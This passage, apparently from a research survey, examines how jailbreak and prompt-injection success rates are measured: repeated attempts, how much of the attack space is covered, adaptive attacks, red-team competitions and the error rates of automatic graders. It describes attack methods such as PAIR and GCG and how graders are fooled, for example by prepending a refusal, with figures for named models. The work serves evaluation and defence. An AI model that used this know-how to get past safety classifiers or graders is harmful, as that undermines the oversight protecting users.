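All of these calculations assume that attempts are independent and have the same chance of success. Zhang and colleagues found that their own early tests broke this assumption. One of their attacks always produced the same text, and they had set the model's temperature to zero with a fixed random seed, so their 100 responses were essentially one attempt repeated 100 times. They now recommend counting how many responses are distinct. A low count is a warning sign, although it can also mean that a filter returns the same refusal each time.

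Attackers who learn from failures also break the assumption. PAIR revises its prompt after each refusal, so its tenth attempt may have a better chance than its first. Biroli states that his model does not cover such attacks. The formula can underestimate an adaptive attacker's success, or overestimate it if the attacker keeps refining a poor idea.

It is hard to measure how much adapting helps an attacker. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports an 86% success rate for attacks that continue over five turns of conversation, compared with 35% for a single turn, and attributes the gain to the attacker's ability to adapt. But if all requests were equally hard, five independent tries with a 35% chance each would succeed 88% of the time. Because requests vary in difficulty, the actual figure would probably be somewhat lower, but the two rates alone don't show how much of the gain came from adapting. *MT-JailBench*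 (2026) notes that a higher rate in such tests may reflect better prompts, better decisions about when to retry, or just a larger search.

Even the meaning of one attempt varies. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) reports ASR@1 for conversations of up to five turns, so one attempt can include five messages from the attacker. In Nguyen and colleagues' main test, GCG got one final response per request, but only after 250 rounds of search with 512 candidates in each. Counting only the responses from the model under attack would understate the effort GCG took, so a full account also has to include the computing power and any other models that the attacker used.

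Defenders can also limit the number of attempts. On the list with α = 0.4 and β = 4, stopping an attacker after ten attempts keeps the ASR to 41%, compared with 74% after a hundred. An attacker with ten unlinked accounts can still make a hundred attempts. Tests run through a developer API, with no limits or suspensions, therefore represent an attacker with many accounts better than a casual user with one.

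### Choosing the number of attempts

Which K to use depends on the attacker and what counts as harm. When each harmful response adds a little damage, as with bulk spam, the average success rate per attempt is the right measure. Multiplying this rate by the number of attempts gives the expected number of harmful responses, even if some requests succeed far more often than others.

K should be larger for a person who wants one particular answer and will keep trying. Cost sets a rough upper limit on K, but that limit can be high. Hughes and colleagues spent only $9 to run their attack with 100 attempts on GPT-4o. For the parcel scam, K might be five for a bored teenager and several hundred for a criminal with a script, so ASR@1 would badly understate how often the criminal could succeed.

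Some attackers need a jailbreak that keeps working, for instance to sell it or build it into a product. A high ASR@K overstates their chance of success. When Hughes and colleagues sent successful prompts again, only about 20% of the responses were harmful. A test for this kind of attacker should measure the final prompt's success rate on new attempts.

When a single success by anyone would be a disaster, K has to count all users' attempts together. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, a test of 100 attempts will probably find nothing, but 100,000 attempts across all users would almost certainly produce a success. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures at this scale. They estimate how likely each of several hundred queries is to produce a harmful answer, then use the ten most dangerous to predict how likely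 the worst query in a much larger set is to produce one.

Misuse forecasts that extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. That is crude, but more informative than reporting no failures in 900 queries. The method assumes that later queries resemble the tested ones and that attackers do not adapt, so it is little help in predicting the risk from someone who invents a new attack after release.

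A team that doesn't know which of these decisions its readers face can avoid choosing a single K. If it keeps all M responses to each request, instead of stopping at the first success, it can calculate the ASR for any K up to M. Zhang and colleagues give the formula for a request with x successes among the M responses:

chance of at least one success in K = 1 − C(M − x, K) ÷ C(M, K)

If 2 of 100 responses to a request are successes, a random ten of those responses contain at least one success 19% of the time. Averaging this probability over all the requests gives the point for K = 10 on the curve of success rate against number of attempts, K. The team can calculate the points for other values of K from the same responses, without more calls to the model. If the team stops sampling each request at its first success, it has only a rough idea of how often that request would have succeeded again.

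## How much of the space of attacks is covered

The calculations for repeated attempts describe an attacker who keeps using one attack. Attackers can also switch attacks, and a test includes only those the testers knew about and had the resources to run. Nobody has a list of all possible attacks, so every test has some coverage error.

The effect on the attack success rate (ASR) depends on the target quantity. If the target is an average over the attacks that people really use, then

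true average = w × (ASR of the tested attacks) + (1 − w) × (ASR of the others)

where w is the share of real use that the tested attacks make up. If they make up 80% of real use and succeed 5% of the time, while the rest succeed 50% of the time, the true average is 14%. The error could also go the other way, if the untested attacks are mostly feeble. For a claim about the worst case, missing attacks can only make the result too low, so a low ASR limits the risk only from the attacks that someone tried.

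### Many settings of one attack

Even a single attack usually has more versions than anyone tests. When Maple and colleagues ran PAIR on Mistral-7B with nine settings, the best setting had an attack success rate of 69%, but at least one of the nine succeeded in 88% of cases.

Most of the variant sensitivity of 0.425 comes from including short runs. PAIR's three templates scored 53%, 55% and 69% with three rounds of revision, and the sensitivity across those three runs is only 0.14. Together, those runs covered 88% of the requests, and the shorter runs added no others.

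Maple and colleagues also tried an attack that teaches the model a made-up code. They tested it at 36 settings on three models, and its results varied more. On Llama 3.1 8B, 24 of the 36 settings never worked and the best had an ASR of 17%, but 43% of the requests succeeded under at least one setting.

Variety may not explain the 26-point difference. As with PAIR, every extra setting is also an extra attempt, and Maple and colleagues ran no repeats for comparison. Depending on how much the requests differ in difficulty, 36 attempts at the best setting alone could have succeeded on anywhere from 17 requests to nearly all of them.

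The full results contain a partial check. One of the attack's two parameters sets how many of the 26 letters the code leaves unchanged. On every model, the best setting left all 26 unchanged, so the code did not disguise the request. Six of the 36 settings leave every letter unchanged, and they differ only in the number of practice examples before the request, so they are close to repeats of one another.

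| Model | Best single setting | Union of the six settings that change no letters | Union of all 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 83% | 85% |
| Mistral-7B | 81% | 95% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 31% | 43% |

These near-repeats account for 14 of the 26 extra points on Llama, 14 of 19 on Mistral and 31 of 33 on Qwen. Changing the number of examples does alter the attack, so the check is imperfect, but much of the apparent variety may be repeated attempts at nearly the same attack.

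Trying 36 settings on each request also gives the grader 36 chances to mistake a failure for a success. With a false positive rate of 1% and independent errors, it would mark about 30% of requests as broken even if no attack worked. That probably didn't happen on Llama, where 24 of the settings produced 2,400 responses and no recorded successes, but responses at the other 12 settings may have been easier to misjudge.

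### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

Most tests reuse attacks developed against another model or defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this misses by adapting attacks to each of 12 published defences. Some of these defend against jailbreaks and others against prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in an email or web page that the model reads while working for its user. Most of the defences' inventors had reported ASRs near zero, but the adapted attacks raised most ASRs above 90%. Against one defence, a benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time and the adapted attacks succeeded 96% of the time. The team checked the successes by hand to make sure the attacks had not just fooled the grader.

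These figures are for attackers with a lot of computing power. Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken, and deliberately did not study how much work it took. They also chose the attack they thought most likely to beat each defence, so the 90% figure can't be used to estimate what an ordinary attacker would achieve.

An ASR measured under adaptive attack can also underestimate what a stronger attacker would achieve. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) covers three of the same defences and reports ASRs of up to 50% under adaptive attack. Nasr and colleagues had reached between 71% and 96% on those three. The newer tests used 40 cases picked for being vulnerable, which should have made high rates easier to get. The models and cases differed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a stronger attacker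 can find many successful attacks that a weaker adaptive one misses.

Newer models show the same gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* reports about 47,000 runs of fixed disguises against each of two Anthropic models, with confirmed successes in 0.17% of runs on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. A developer who had used only these disguises would have reported almost no risk. A search that rewrites its prompts after each refusal succeeded on 8.5% and 5.0% of requests, respectively.

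The choice of attacks also affects how models compare. Under that adaptive search, Opus 4.8 and the newer Fable 5.1 had similar rates, 8.5% and 8.8%. Under a one-shot attack based on persuasion, the rates were 3.0% and 7.6%. The red team had changed the model that writes the attacks before it tested Fable 5.1, so a better attacker may explain part of that gap. It had also planned a third attack on Fable 5.1 but dropped it because of the cost.

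### People, programs and public competitions

Different kinds of red team miss different attacks. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compares automated and manual attempts at the same set of challenges. Automated attempts succeeded more often on most challenges, especially where systematic searching helped, but people sometimes did better on challenges that required a new idea.

On a selected set of scenarios, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the more than 500 participants in a public competition collectively succeeded every time. A typical participant might have done worse than the automated search.

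Public competitions bring in many attackers, but the organisers don't control what they try. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Only 0.5% of attempts against the most robust model, Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded, but participants succeeded at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%). The 0.5% depends on how much effort people put into hopeless attempts, and the 35% depends on how long the competition ran.

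A few skilled people found many of the attacks. Dziemian and colleagues identified five families of attack that worked across several scenarios and models with only small changes, and four of the five each came from a single person. If those four people had not taken part in the competition, the other participants might not have found their attacks.

Coverage also depends on which model the attacks were found on. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, whereas none of those that had succeeded against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. A collection of attacks found on weaker models can therefore lack the ones needed to test a strong model. Attacks also transferred between models in an earlier competition, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) treats this as a sign of shared weaknesses.

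Participants in Dziemian and colleagues' competition knew more about their targets than real attackers usually would, which raised the success rates. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are to single-turn attacks, but the competition can't bound the success rate of attacks that nobody thought of.

### Languages, long conversations, images and tools

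The most common jailbreak tests send text, mostly in English, and grade one reply. They leave out most of the ways people use current models. Some tests include translation into a rare language, but success in one language is weak evidence of success in another. HarmBench has some requests with images, though text results get most of the attention. In studies of longer conversations, such as AutoAdv, it is unclear how much of the added success comes from extra tries. Dziemian and colleagues' competition covered tools, coding and computer use, but gave the attacker a single turn.

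Results from one of these areas can be a poor guide to another. In the competition, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had an ASR of 8.9% when it called software tools and 16.2% when it operated a computer through screenshots. Across all the models, the ASR was higher for tools (4.8%) than for computer use (3.1%).

Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Ten attacks in 20 languages, at three conversation lengths, with and without images, make 1,200 combinations. Trying 100 requests once with each combination takes 120,000 runs per model.

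### Estimating what nobody has found yet

Ecologists have a similar problem when they survey a forest and want to know what they have missed. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied their methods to automated software testing by treating each kind of program behaviour as a species. The simplest of these methods is the Good–Turing estimate:

chance that the next draw is of a new type ≈ f₁ ÷ n

where n is the number of draws so far and f₁ is the number of types seen exactly once.

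Suppose a developer draws 500 attacks at random from its logs and replays them on a new model. The model refuses 480. Of the 20 failures, nine are of one type, six are of another, and five are each the only one of their kind. The estimated chance that the next attack reveals a new type of failure is 5 ÷ 500, or 1%. This is because any of the 500 attacks could have been drawn last, and only the five one-offs would then have revealed a type of failure not seen in the other 499. The estimate does not measure how many types remain unseen, which could be two or two thousand.

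The Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next attack will be of an unseen type is rough with only 500 draws. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee by McAllester and Ortiz that holds for any distribution of types. With 95% probability, the estimate is within about 23 percentage points of the true value for 500 draws and 1.6 points for 100,000. Typical errors are smaller than these limits.

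In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) adapt the idea for developers who keep checking the estimate and stop testing once it looks low enough. Stopping this way would invalidate an ordinary margin of error. They tested their method on records of about 5,000 coding sessions, with the failures sorted into 538 types. It needed about 3,000 sessions on average to show with 95% confidence that the chance of a new type was below 10%.

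These methods assume that the draws are random and come from the distribution the model will face after release. Li and colleagues can correct for a different distribution only if the tester knows how it differs. They add that if the chance of a new failure could change arbitrarily from one draw to the next, the problem would be "hopeless", because past draws would carry no information about future ones.

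A strategic attacker comes close to creating that situation. Someone who discovers an unseen type of failure will use it again and may post it online. A type that made up one attack in 10,000 on Monday could make up half of them by Friday. The 1% in the example is the chance that random traffic turns up something new, and it doesn't limit how often someone searching for new failures will succeed.

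Estimates of the remaining risk are less reliable when the red team learns as it goes, even without an outside attacker. Böhme's early experiments suggested that the estimates were fairly accurate for a fuzzer (a program that feeds software large numbers of generated inputs) that learns from its results. But Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that the standard estimates substantially understate the remaining risk for such tools, because the chance of finding a given error rises as the search learns. An engineer who trusted these estimates might stop testing orders of magnitude too early. PAIR and human red teams also learn, so estimates based on their results would probably understate the remaining risk too.

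Böhme (2018) points out in *Assurance in Software Testing* that the estimate also covers only failures the tester can recognise. If a jailbreak grader never flags some type of harmful response, that type will not appear even among those seen only once.

### Average or worst case

Some researchers doubt that a success rate averaged over attacks is meaningful. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence should be judged by how well it withstands the strongest attacker, who has no reason to use an attack that fails. An average over a test's attacks mostly reflects which attacks were included. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface*, the attack success rate on Opus 4.8 across four families of attack is 2.0% if every run counts equally, 4.8% if every family does, and 8.5% for the strongest family alone. The 2.0% is low mainly because 70% of the runs used fixed disguises.

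People who want an average can answer that this is a fault in the weights. Chouldechova and colleagues' threat model requires the tester to state which attackers and conditions the rate covers, and logs of real misuse could supply the weights. An average also shows things that a worst case hides. Nasr and colleagues themselves accept that filters a determined attacker can beat are still useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that finding an input that causes a failure does not establish how often the failure occurs. A company needs that frequency to predict how many scam messages its model will write.

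A worst-case estimate also needs a stated limit on effort, because nearly every defence fails against unlimited effort. A tester can limit the queries, hours or budget and report the best attack found within that limit, or instead report the resources a reliable jailbreak requires, as FAR.AI does.

As with the number of attempts, the choice between an average and a worst case depends on the harm. An average suits harms that add up, but it requires data on real attackers. Outside testers rarely have this data, and it goes out of date whenever a new attack spreads. The worst case within a stated effort suits harms where one success is a disaster, even though a test can only give a lower bound on it.

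### Evidence that would narrow the gap

The easiest improvement would be to repeat Maple and colleagues' experiment with 36 runs of the best setting alongside the 36 different settings. The difference between the two unions would show how much variety adds beyond extra attempts. Giving fixed attacks, adaptive programs and people the same budget against the same model would show how much of the adaptive advantage comes from adapting rather than from a larger budget.

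Two red teams could also attack one model without sharing notes and then compare their lists. Ecologists use the overlap between two independent samples to estimate a whole population, with a formula that *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) sets out:

total number of types ≈ (types found by team A × types found by team B) ÷ types found by both

If two red teams find 20 and 15 types of attack, with ten in common, the estimated total is 30 (20 × 15 / 10). Together they have found 25, so about five remain. But red teams read the same papers, so their findings overlap more than independent samples would, which makes the estimate too low.

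The most direct evidence would come from attacks that appear after a model's release. A developer could collect the successful ones from the first six months and count how many belong to types that its own tests had included. If 12 of 40 did, the tests covered 30% of the attacks that later worked. That figure would understate the tests' coverage if the developer had fixed the weaknesses they found, because attacks on those weaknesses would no longer succeed or be counted. Trying both the 40 attacks and those that the fixes had stopped on the version from before the fixes would give a fairer figure.

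Dziemian and colleagues plan to hold their competition every quarter, with new scenarios and the latest models. They sorted the attacks from the first competition into 27 strategies, so each new round could show how many winning attacks fall outside that list.

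## How often the grader is wrong

Large jailbreak tests, including competitions, produce far more responses than people can read, so an automatic grader usually decides which attacks succeeded. Any attack it misjudges is counted wrongly in the attack success rate (ASR).

Researchers' estimates of grader accuracy differ widely, partly because each team tested the graders on a very different mix of responses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that four well-known graders did little better than chance on responses to common attacks. Other audits found that some of the same graders were right more than 90% of the time.

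### Four kinds of grader and three ideas of success

Researchers use four kinds of grader. The simplest is a list of refusal phrases. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested a list of 37, including common ones such as "never" and "is not", which also appear in compliant answers. Trained classifiers, such as HarmBench's grader and Meta's Llama Guard 3, are language models fine-tuned on labelled responses. Prompted graders are general-purpose models given written grading instructions. The fourth kind is human graders, whom researchers mostly use to check the other three.

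Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers. For grading, 39 used trained classifiers, 35 used prompted models, 14 used refusal phrases and 13 used human graders, often in combination. Only five papers gave their own definition of the harm the grader was supposed to detect, while 23 gave none, and most of the others used one from earlier work or let the grading model decide what counted as harmful.

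As with the benchmarks, success can mean that the model stopped refusing, that it tried to do what the attacker asked, or that it produced something the attacker could use.

Human labellers also need a definition of a successful jailbreak. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, labellers looked for an intent to comply, so they could count malicious code that would not run as a success. In *JADES*, Chu, Li and colleagues (2025) asked whether the response achieved the attacker's goal. Wan and colleagues varied the standard by request. For weapons or hacking, steps towards the goal were enough even if they wouldn't work, but fake news had to be capable of causing harm. One model had answered a fake-news request with an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Whether Llama Guard 3 was wrong to flag it for violence, or HarmBench's classifier was wrong to treat it as parody, depends on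 the definition used.

Many published jailbreak rates would be lower if only complete answers counted as successes. Chu, Li and colleagues regraded five attacks and sorted the successes into partial and full. Wherever an attack succeeded on more than three of the 100 requests, at most a quarter of its successes were full. The real share is probably higher, because their automatic grader marked as partial 48 of the 117 successes that humans had labeled full.

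### From the true rate to the measured rate

Once the definition is fixed, two numbers describe a grader's errors. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it marks as successes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that it marks as successes. If α is the true success rate with one attempt per request, then on average

measured ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

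Suppose 20 of 1,000 responses are real successes, so α is 2%, and the grader has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.05. It marks 18 of the 20 real successes and 49 of the 980 failures as successes, 67 in all. The measured rate is therefore 6.7%, more than three times the true rate, and almost three-quarters of the recorded successes are false.

The same grader would report a true jailbreak rate of 80% as 73%, because most attempts now succeed and it misses more successes than it wrongly flags failures. These errors cancel out when the true rate is one in three. The grader makes a model look less safe than it is when the true rate is lower than that, and safer when it is higher.

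Missed successes matter most when a test has a high threshold. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) counts a jailbreak as universal if its attack success rate exceeds 75% in at least one area, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. If a grader missed a third of real successes, a jailbreak that always works would score about 67% and would not count as universal.

Anyone who knows the error rates can solve the formula for the true rate:

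α = (measured ASR − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In the example, it gives (0.067 − 0.05) ÷ 0.85, or 2%.

A grader with the same error rates on two models shrinks the measured difference between them but, sampling error aside, keeps them in the right order. With a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.05, a true gap of 10 points appears as 8.5. If the error rates differ between the models, the order can be wrong. In the example from Chouldechova and colleagues, differing error rates made two equally safe models appear as 60% and 46%, although the grader was 80% accurate on both.

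Correcting both results with the grader's average error rates would widen the gap between the two models from 14 points to about 23, when it should be zero. The TPRs of 0.90 and 0.76 average 0.83, and the FPRs of 0.30 and 0.16 average 0.23, so the corrected rates are about 62% and 38%. The correction works only with separate error rates for each model.

Chouldechova and colleagues cite a finding by Andriushchenko and co-authors that Claude 2.1 had a distinctive harmless way of responding, which two graders often mistook for compliance. The graders rarely made the same mistake on other models.

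### False alarms over many attempts

False alarms build up over K attempts in the same way as real successes. If the grader's errors are independent, the share of unbreakable requests that it marks as broken is

1 − (1 − FPR)^K

A false positive rate of just 0.1% would mark 63% of unbreakable requests as broken after 1,000 attempts.

For that figure to stay below 5%, the grader could wrongly flag no more than about one in 20,000 failures. To be confident that its error rate was that low, a team would have to test it on about 60,000 real failures and find no mistakes. The largest set of human labels in any audit described here has fewer than 7,000.

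A grader's errors are not really independent. A grader that misgrades one scam-spotting leaflet will probably misgrade the next, so its mistakes cluster on certain requests and the total rises more slowly than the formula predicts. Attacks that use a grader's scores to choose among responses have the opposite effect, because they search for whatever that grader scores highly.

A person can catch the grader's false alarms with fairly little work by reading the responses it recorded as successes. If a test stops at the first recorded success for each request, 100 requests produce at most 100 responses to read. When the person finds a false alarm, the test can resume on that request.

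### The same responses under different graders

Nguyen and colleagues also used a trained classifier to grade the translation attack that had scored 96.0% under phrase matching and 2.7% under a prompted model. The classifier gave 62.7%. It was stricter than the prompted model on an attack that uses a fictional scenario, recording no successes on any of three models, while the prompted model recorded 37.3%.

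Some attacks produced several responses per request, and the three graders did not always score the same one. This may explain part of their disagreement over translation, but it cannot explain their disagreement over the fictional scenario, which produced a single response each time. Without human labels for the full set, nobody can tell how much of that disagreement comes from grading errors and how much from different definitions of success.

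Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, found similar disagreement in Garak, an open-source program that runs many kinds of attack automatically. They collected about 23,000 responses from three models in 25 attack categories, then compared Garak's default graders, most of them keyword rules, with a model prompted to grade the responses. The two disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 categories and on more than half in six.

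Erez and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as a reference to determine which grader was right in the 22 disputed categories. The default graders matched it 72% of the time and the prompted model 89%. A majority vote of three prompted models reached 88.1%, slightly below the best of the three alone. In one category the default graders matched the reference on only 2% of responses, so they were probably checking for something else.

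The reference grader is a weak point in this study. It agreed with a human labeller on 93% of 200 responses, so its error rate of 7% is not far below the 11% measured for the prompted model. Both are language models, so they may also make the same mistakes, which would make the prompted model look better than it is.

Different grading models can give very different results from the same instructions. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) kept the grading prompt fixed and changed only the model that followed it. One attack's measured success rate ranged from 6% to 88%. The three grading models were small, with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and results may vary less among larger ones.

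### Checking graders against people

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested four graders on 596 human-labelled responses from HarmBench's validation set. HarmBench's own classifier caught 97.4% of the successful jailbreaks, and 83.5% of the responses it flagged were real successes. The other three graders, small models prompted to judge the responses, raised few false alarms but caught only 65%, 17% and 6% of the successes.

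Gao's figures imply that about 45% of the responses were real successes. The classifier would have put the attack success rate for these responses at 53%, and the prompted models would have put it at 36%, 8% and 3%. Gao did not tune the grading prompts and used models with no more than about 7 billion parameters, so these results are better evidence about carelessly chosen graders than about the best available ones.

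In ordinary tests, the share of real successes is often much lower. Wan and colleagues ran GCG against Llama 2 and Llama 3 on all 520 AdvBench requests, and one of the researchers labelled the 1,040 responses without seeing any grader's verdict. Only 48 (4.6%) were successes. The table shows how eight graders did on those responses.

| Grader | Successes caught, of 48 | Failures wrongly flagged, of 992 | Measured ASR |
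|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 41 (85%) | 27 (2.7%) | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 45 (94%) | 20 (2.0%) | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 27 (56%) | 6 (0.6%) | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 13 (27%) | 45 (4.5%) | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o, score from 1 to 5, no criteria | 32 (67%) | 16 (1.6%) | 4.6% |
| GPT-4o, safe or unsafe, no criteria | 38 (79%) | 12 (1.2%) | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o, score from 0 to 10, written criteria | 41 (85%) | 24 (2.4%) | 6.3% |
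| GPT-4o, yes or no, written criteria | 39 (81%) | 8 (0.8%) | 4.5% |

The grader that scored responses from 1 to 5 missed 16 successful jailbreaks, a third of the total, but still got the overall rate exactly right because it also happened to count 16 failed attempts as successes. These errors would not have cancelled on a model with a different true rate. The measured rate also depended on the cutoff, and would have fallen from 4.6% to 1.3% if only scores of 5 had counted as successes.

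Accuracy is a poor measure of a grader when successful jailbreaks are this rare. A grader that called every response a failure would have been right 95.4% of the time, compared with 92.3% for OpenAI's moderation tool. The tool checks the response without the request, and it often flagged refusals that mentioned bombs.

HarmBench's classifier caught 97% of real successes in Gao's test and 56% in this one. It wrongly flagged about 16% of failures as successes in Gao's test and 0.6% in this one. The two tests used different responses and somewhat different definitions of success.

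The grader's error rates also differed between the two models in Wan and colleagues' test. It caught 17 of 22 successful jailbreaks on Llama 2 but only 10 of 26 on Llama 3, mostly because it missed fake news and fake reviews. It therefore made Llama 2 look easier to jailbreak, with a success rate of 4.4% compared with 1.9% for Llama 3. OpenAI's tool gave the opposite order, with 3.5% for Llama 2 and 7.7% for Llama 3. The human labels gave rates of 4.2% and 5.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

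Automatic graders can also understate success. For *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), one person relabelled 618 responses, most of which had received conflicting verdicts or none from the grader. The person marked 494 as successes, compared with 402 under the automatic labels. Using the person's labels raised the attack success rate by up to 6 percentage points, depending on the safeguard.

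### The coin-flip result

*A Coin Flip for Safety* tested four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on 100 HarmBench requests. It used plain repeated prompting, GCG, PAIR, the random-changes attack that Hughes and colleagues introduced, and a version of GCG guided by a grader's scores. A trained version of the StrongREJECT grader screened the responses, and people labelled only those it flagged.

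The researchers labelled 2,370 responses themselves, and outside labellers did another 4,272. They rated each response from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance) and counted 3 or higher as harmful. When the researchers reviewed 90 of the outside labellers' assignments, they agreed with 95% of the verdicts on whether a response was harmful.

The researchers then tested four graders (Llama Guard 3, HarmBench's classifier, Aegis-Guard and JailJudge) on 2,746 of the labelled responses. For every pairing of model and attack, half the responses were harmful and half harmless, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. On plain prompts, HarmBench's classifier was right 45% of the time for responses from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for those from Gemma 27B. The study gives the average accuracy across all graders as 57% in one place and 53% in another.

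Changing the cutoff did not help. On Llama 3.1 8B, JailJudge scored a randomly chosen harmful response higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

Panels of graders also failed. On several requests, the four graders agreed almost unanimously but were mostly wrong. When three of them misjudged a response, the fourth usually did too, so a majority vote could do little to correct their errors.

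The researchers multiplied each attack's success rate (ASR) by precision, the share of flagged responses that people judged harmful. In the case they highlight, the random-changes attack fell from the highest ASR to the lowest. It makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, which gives a grader many chances to flag something harmless. More rounds of optimisation did not consistently make the responses more harmful. The researchers suggest that some of the reported progress in attacks comes from getting better at fooling graders.

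### How far the coin-flip result reaches

The screening step probably explains much of the poor accuracy. One grader had already misjudged every harmless response in the test, and the screening had removed the ordinary refusals that make up most of a jailbreak test.

Suppose 1,000 responses contain 50 real successes, and a screening grader flags 45 of them plus 95 of the 950 failures. A second grader flags 30 of the 50 successes, including 27 that the first grader flagged. It also wrongly flags 50 failures, including 45 that the first grader flagged. The second grader is right about 93% of all 1,000 responses. If it is tested only on responses the first grader flagged, in a sample with equal numbers of successes and failures, it is right about 56% of the time.

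Balancing the classes removes the easy credit a grader gets when most responses are failures, but it cannot by itself explain poor scores, because a grader with a high true positive rate and a low false positive rate still scores well on a balanced set. For comparison, one of the two test sets in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) has 330 responses from GPT-4o mini, with all refusals removed. People judged 73 of these responses to be successes. The JADES grader was right on 95.2% of the 330 responses, StrongREJECT's on 93.0% and JailbreakBench's on 85.5%.

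A grader that called everything a failure would have scored 78% on that set, so those figures make the graders look somewhat better than they are. Mu's results imply that on a version with equal numbers of successes and failures, the JADES grader would still have scored about 94% and JailbreakBench's about 82%. HarmBench's classifier, one of the four in the coin-flip study, ranked third of the six. Hard responses and balanced classes therefore do not reduce every grader to guessing. The prior screening, the weaker target models and the definition of harm remain possible explanations for the difference.

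Llama Guard 3 does far better than chance in less selective tests. It correctly graded 97.8% of Wan and colleagues' responses. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), it agreed with two people on 92 of 97 responses (94.8%), and all five disagreements were false alarms.

The coin-flip study's counts and percentages also conflict. It reports 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but the counts give the opposite percentages. The total is 6,642 in most places but 6,442 in one. Correcting an ASR of 50% for precision would give 11% if the counts are right, since only 22% of the flagged responses would be harmful, and 39% if the percentages are right. The study says that higher harm ratings were rarer, which suggests the counts are right.

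Precision correction leaves out the successes that the grader missed. For a single attempt, multiplying the ASR by precision gives TPR × α, which counts only the successes that the grader caught. Gao's classifier missed few, so the correction turns 53% into 44%, close to the true 45%. For the weakest prompted model, it turns 3.0% into 2.7%.

The correction can also go too far when there are many attempts per request. If 22% of flagged responses are real jailbreaks and a request has five flagged responses, the chance that at least one is real is about 71%, assuming independence. Multiplying the number of such requests by 0.22 would badly undercount those that were broken. The researchers recognise this and recommend collecting several flagged responses per request before calling it broken.

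The study shows that four established graders could not separate another grader's real successes from its false alarms. Anyone who runs thousands of attempts and keeps whatever a grader flags will collect many false alarms, and a second grader of the same type may not be able to filter them out. The study doesn't show that graders do no better than chance on typical responses from an ordinary test.

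### Convincing nonsense and misleading style

Some wrong answers closely resemble right ones. Chu, Li and colleagues describe a request for bomb instructions that produced a neatly formatted list of baking ingredients. Smaller errors are harder to spot, such as one wrong critical quantity in a response that names the right materials. To test whether graders catch such errors, the researchers wrote 50 questions with reference answers from Wikipedia and collected 200 jailbreak responses. Adding a step that checked individual facts raised their grader's accuracy by more than ten percentage points, to 97%.

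Human graders also have difficulty judging answers outside their expertise. Wan and colleagues found that an annotator who can program can tell whether code would work, but may accept an invented claim about the history of an unfamiliar country. Experts would have to check responses about weapons, because a test that uses general annotators will mostly measure whether an answer sounds right.

Whether a grader is wrong to count convincing nonsense as a jailbreak depends on how the test defines a jailbreak. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites research on models that produce deceptive, harmful-sounding answers. A grader can reasonably count such an answer if the test measures intent to comply, but not if it measures harm, because the attacker has gained nothing.

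A response's style can also make a grader miss a successful jailbreak. Gao took harmful responses that the graders had correctly flagged and added harmless text around them, such as an opening refusal, without changing the harmful part. At least one such addition reversed the verdict on 57% to 100% of the responses, depending on which model was prompted to grade them. HarmBench's classifier reversed its verdict on only 3.4%, but an attack designed with access to its internal workings fooled it in 21 of 30 cases.

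Two people then read 80 of the responses whose verdict had changed and disagreed on five. After review, Gao concluded that all 80 were still harmful. In two of the five disagreements, the opening refusal had misled a reader as well as the grader. A grader with this weakness could understate the attack success rate for models that habitually begin with a warning and then comply.

### Validation, correction and better instructions

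Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a grader's accuracy separately for each model and, where relevant, each attack. Chu, Li and colleagues' regrading of one attack supports this recommendation. The attack's success rate was 90% on Llama 2 and 78% on GPT-4 with JailbreakBench's grader, but 49% and 72% with the JADES grader. The regrading made GPT-4 the easier target, whereas reducing both published figures by the same proportion would have left Llama 2 as the easier one.

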